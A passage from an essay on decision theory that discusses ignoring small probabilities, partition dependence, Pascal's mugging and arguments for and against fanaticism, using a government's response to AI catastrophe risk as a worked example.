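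Forecasts of AI catastrophe may lie between the two cases, since a forecaster's total can itself depend on the list of possibilities they started from. Replacing naive discounting with expected utility or tail discounting would not correct that dependence.

Gustafsson considers counting two states as different only if some possible option has different outcomes in them. This removes some of the arbitrariness, but Gustafsson expects it to greatly increase the number of states, because for almost any split, some possible option has different outcomes in the two parts. That would be even worse for a discounter, since nearly every state would then fall below the threshold.

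### Discounting as a rule of thumb

A person can also ignore small probabilities to save effort, as regulators do. Such a rule of thumb only has to give the same answer as a full calculation most of the time, and its user has to recognise when it won't. It doesn't need support from a principle of decision theory or from the coarse evidence that Rethink Priorities appeals to.

Suppose a person ignores some possibilities with a total probability of q, and that one option leads by L units of expected utility on the rescaled remainder. Let D be the largest difference that the choice could make in any of the ignored possibilities. Ignoring them can't reverse the verdict of expected utility if

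(1 − q) × L > q × D

In the government's case, doing nothing is better by 1 unit if there is no catastrophe, because the programme costs 1 unit. If a catastrophe would otherwise happen, the programme could make things 999 units better. If the total risk is 1 in 10,000, the left side is about 1 and the right side about 0.1, so the government can safely ignore the risk. If the total risk is 10%, the left side is 0.9 and the right side 99.9, so the government can't safely ignore it. Dividing the catastrophe into 1,001 scenarios makes no difference, because q is the total probability of everything ignored. The government would make a mistake only if it tested each scenario separately, because each one would seem safe to ignore.

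*Some thoughts on fanaticism* advises adding up the risk of many drives before discounting it, which fits well with treating discounting as a rule of thumb. Someone who treats it that way can admit that it fails when applied to pieces of a large risk, much as someone who rounds prices to the nearest dollar knows not to round each of a million one-cent items.

The partition objection therefore doesn't undermine the rule of thumb, as long as people have a rough idea of the total. But the rule doesn't let Pascal dismiss the mugger's offer. In that case, q is 1 in 10 quadrillion, D is 1,000 quadrillion happy days, and L is the one day that Pascal's wallet is worth. The left side is 1 and the right side is 100, so Pascal would have to do the full calculation, and by that calculation he should pay. Because the rule is only a shortcut to expected utility, it can't justify departing from expected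 utility, as Bernoulli wanted to do.

### The intuition that Pascal should keep his wallet

Most people who hear about the mugger think Pascal should refuse, even before they hear of any threshold. Partition dependence doesn't undermine this judgement. Pascal's 1 in 10 quadrillion already covers every way the mugger might keep his promise, so a finer division would not make any single way more likely, and adding them all up would give the same tiny number. If the probability of AI catastrophe is 10%, by contrast, adding up the scenarios reveals a large risk.

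The intuition also doesn't require discounting. If utility has a low enough upper limit, Pascal maximises expected utility by keeping his wallet, whatever the mugger promises and however anyone divides the possibilities. Barrett objects that such a limit has worse consequences in other cases. Suppose someone is almost certain that the world contains ten billion people, but gives a 1-in-10¹⁸ chance to being the only person alive. If ten billion lives bring utility close enough to its limit, this person should prefer one extra life in the improbable case that they are alone to 10⁶⁰ extra lives in the almost certain case that they aren't.

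*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that every way of rejecting fanaticism has serious drawbacks. Among other things, people who reject it have to turn down attractive trade-offs and let their choices depend on remote events they can't affect, such as events in ancient Egypt. They must also either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. These problems are stronger reasons to doubt the intuition against fanaticism than partition dependence is, because they apply even if everyone agrees on how to divide the possibilities.

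The intuition may survive even if Wilkinson is right. In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk defends a form of fanaticism limited to rescuing people and argues that it is compatible with some forms of discounting. Kowalczyk also suggests that even if fanaticism is true, people may often be justified in being reluctant to accept its conclusions. Pascal could therefore accept that no one has found a satisfactory threshold rule and still have good reason to hesitate before handing over his wallet.
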